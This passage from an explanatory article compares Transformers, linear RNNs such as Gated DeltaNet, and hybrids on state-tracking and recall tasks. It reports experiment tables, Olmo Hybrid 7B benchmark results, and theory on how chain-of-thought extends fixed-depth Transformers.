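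Neither kind of layer can solve the task alone, because each fails at one part of it. If the list is 1 followed by zeros, the answer shows whether `a` ends up pointing to the first entry. This requires state tracking, which a Transformer of fixed depth cannot do if TC0 and NC1 differ. If there are no swaps, the task is only recall, which an RNN cannot do if its state grows much more slowly than the list.

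Merrill and colleagues also prove that a hybrid can evaluate true-or-false formulas nested to any depth if enough blank tokens follow the formula to give it extra working space. Whether it can do so without them is an open question.

They trained four-layer networks on all three tasks. The hybrid had three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one attention layer. Gated DeltaNet is a version of DeltaNet that can also let its whole state fade. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Guessing scores 20 per cent on state tracking and 50 per cent on the other two tasks.

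| Task | Transformer | Linear RNN | Hybrid | Linear RNN, no negative eigenvalues | Hybrid, no negative eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State tracking, 8 updates | 28 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| State tracking, 128 updates | 23 | 100 | 100 | 22 | 36 |
| Recall, 128 bits | 96 | 68 | 100 | 67 | 100 |
| State-based recall, 32 swaps and bits | 74 | 100 | 100 | 64 | 69 |
| State-based recall, 128 swaps and bits | 54 | 64 | 100 | 57 | 57 |

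The pattern matches the theory, but both networks also failed at sizes that the proofs do not rule out. The Transformer was already close to guessing at 8 updates, although four layers would be enough to merge 8 swaps in pairs if each layer handled one round. The linear RNN failed to recall 128 bits, although a single head of this size has a state of 8,192 numbers. In both cases, the limit appears to come from the solution that training found.

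The scores also come from the best of many training runs. For state-based recall, Merrill and colleagues tried four settings with five random starts each, so the perfect scores show that the hybrid can learn the task, but not that it usually does. The training programs also included some lines that revealed intermediate values.

### A hybrid language model with 7 billion parameters

To test the design on ordinary text, Merrill and colleagues trained Olmo Hybrid 7B, which closely follows the Transformer Olmo 3 7B. Three quarters of the layers in Olmo 3 use attention limited to the last 4,096 tokens, and Olmo Hybrid replaces these with Gated DeltaNet layers that have the extended range. The remaining quarter keep full attention. The two models have almost the same number of parameters and were each trained on up to 6 trillion tokens.

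The hybrid reached Olmo 3's final score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, with 49 per cent fewer training tokens, and matched Olmo 3's error on web text with 35 per cent fewer. After pretraining, it scored 27.0 on mathematics, against 23.3 for Olmo 3.

Code, the theory's running example, was an exception. The table gives the average score on a group of programming tests and the score on LBPP, a programming test that Olmo 3's developers had held out.

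| Stage | Olmo 3, code | Olmo Hybrid, code | Olmo 3, LBPP | Olmo Hybrid, LBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 19.6 | 17.1 | 6.3 | 2.9 |
| After further training on selected data | 32.1 | 32.9 | 17.8 | 17.7 |
| After training on longer texts | 30.9 | 32.4 | 17.7 | 16.8 |

The hybrid started behind on code and ended slightly ahead on the average, but it never led on LBPP. All of these tests involve writing programs rather than predicting what a program does, so they may be weak evidence about state tracking.

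Another experiment casts doubt on the link between the theory and the gains. Merrill and colleagues trained smaller hybrids of up to a billion parameters with and without negative eigenvalues. At the largest size, the average error was 0.669 with them and 0.667 without, compared with 0.682 for a Transformer. Negative eigenvalues had almost no effect on ordinary text, although they raised accuracy on 128 updates from 36 to 100 per cent. Merrill and colleagues suggest that models that can express more kinds of task learn from less data, but they acknowledge that this result may contradict their explanation and that Gated DeltaNet may help for another reason.

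Grazzi and colleagues found a small effect in the expected direction. Their DeltaNets with the extended range did slightly worse than the originals on general text during training but predicted code and mathematics better.

### When a model can write out its steps

The fixed-depth limit applies to a model that has to answer immediately. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a fixed-depth Transformer that writes T intermediate steps can compute anything a logic circuit with T gates can. Each written token adds another pass through all the layers, and the next pass can read the result.

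For the swaps, writing the current arrangement after each one is enough, as in an execution trace. A much shorter record would not help in general. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) finds that a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the input length, around ten for 1,000 swaps, adds little expressive power, while a number proportional to the length adds substantially more. In Li and colleagues' experiments, which included rearrangements, Transformers that wrote out their steps succeeded with only a few layers, while those that answered directly needed many layers or failed.

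Writing out intermediate states therefore lets a Transformer track variables that it otherwise could not, but it may have to write some 10,000 states to answer a question about one variable in a log of 10,000 updates. A linear RNN with negative eigenvalues could track the variable as it reads.

Another way around the limit is to repeat a layer, as the Universal Transformer does, so that depth grows with the problem. In *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026) built a Universal Transformer with 280 parameters that removes one level of brackets per repetition. It provably evaluates fully bracketed true-or-false expressions of any depth.

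Writing out its steps does not help an RNN with recall in the same way. If its state no longer contains entry 36 of a list, the network cannot write that entry down, and it cannot go back to the input to find it. So a model that writes out its steps can make up for missing recurrent layers more easily than for missing attention.

Merrill and colleagues also trained both 7-billion-parameter models to write long chains of reasoning before answering. The hybrid kept its lead on MMLU (80.5 to 74.9) but scored lower on problems from the 2025 AIME mathematics competition (55.2 to 57.6) and on the programming test LiveCodeBench (65.5 to 67.8). One would expect this if the written steps replaced computation that the recurrent layers would otherwise do. But the training recipe had been developed for Olmo 3, and the hybrid's scores were sensitive to numerical settings during text generation, so either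 factor could explain gaps of two or three points.
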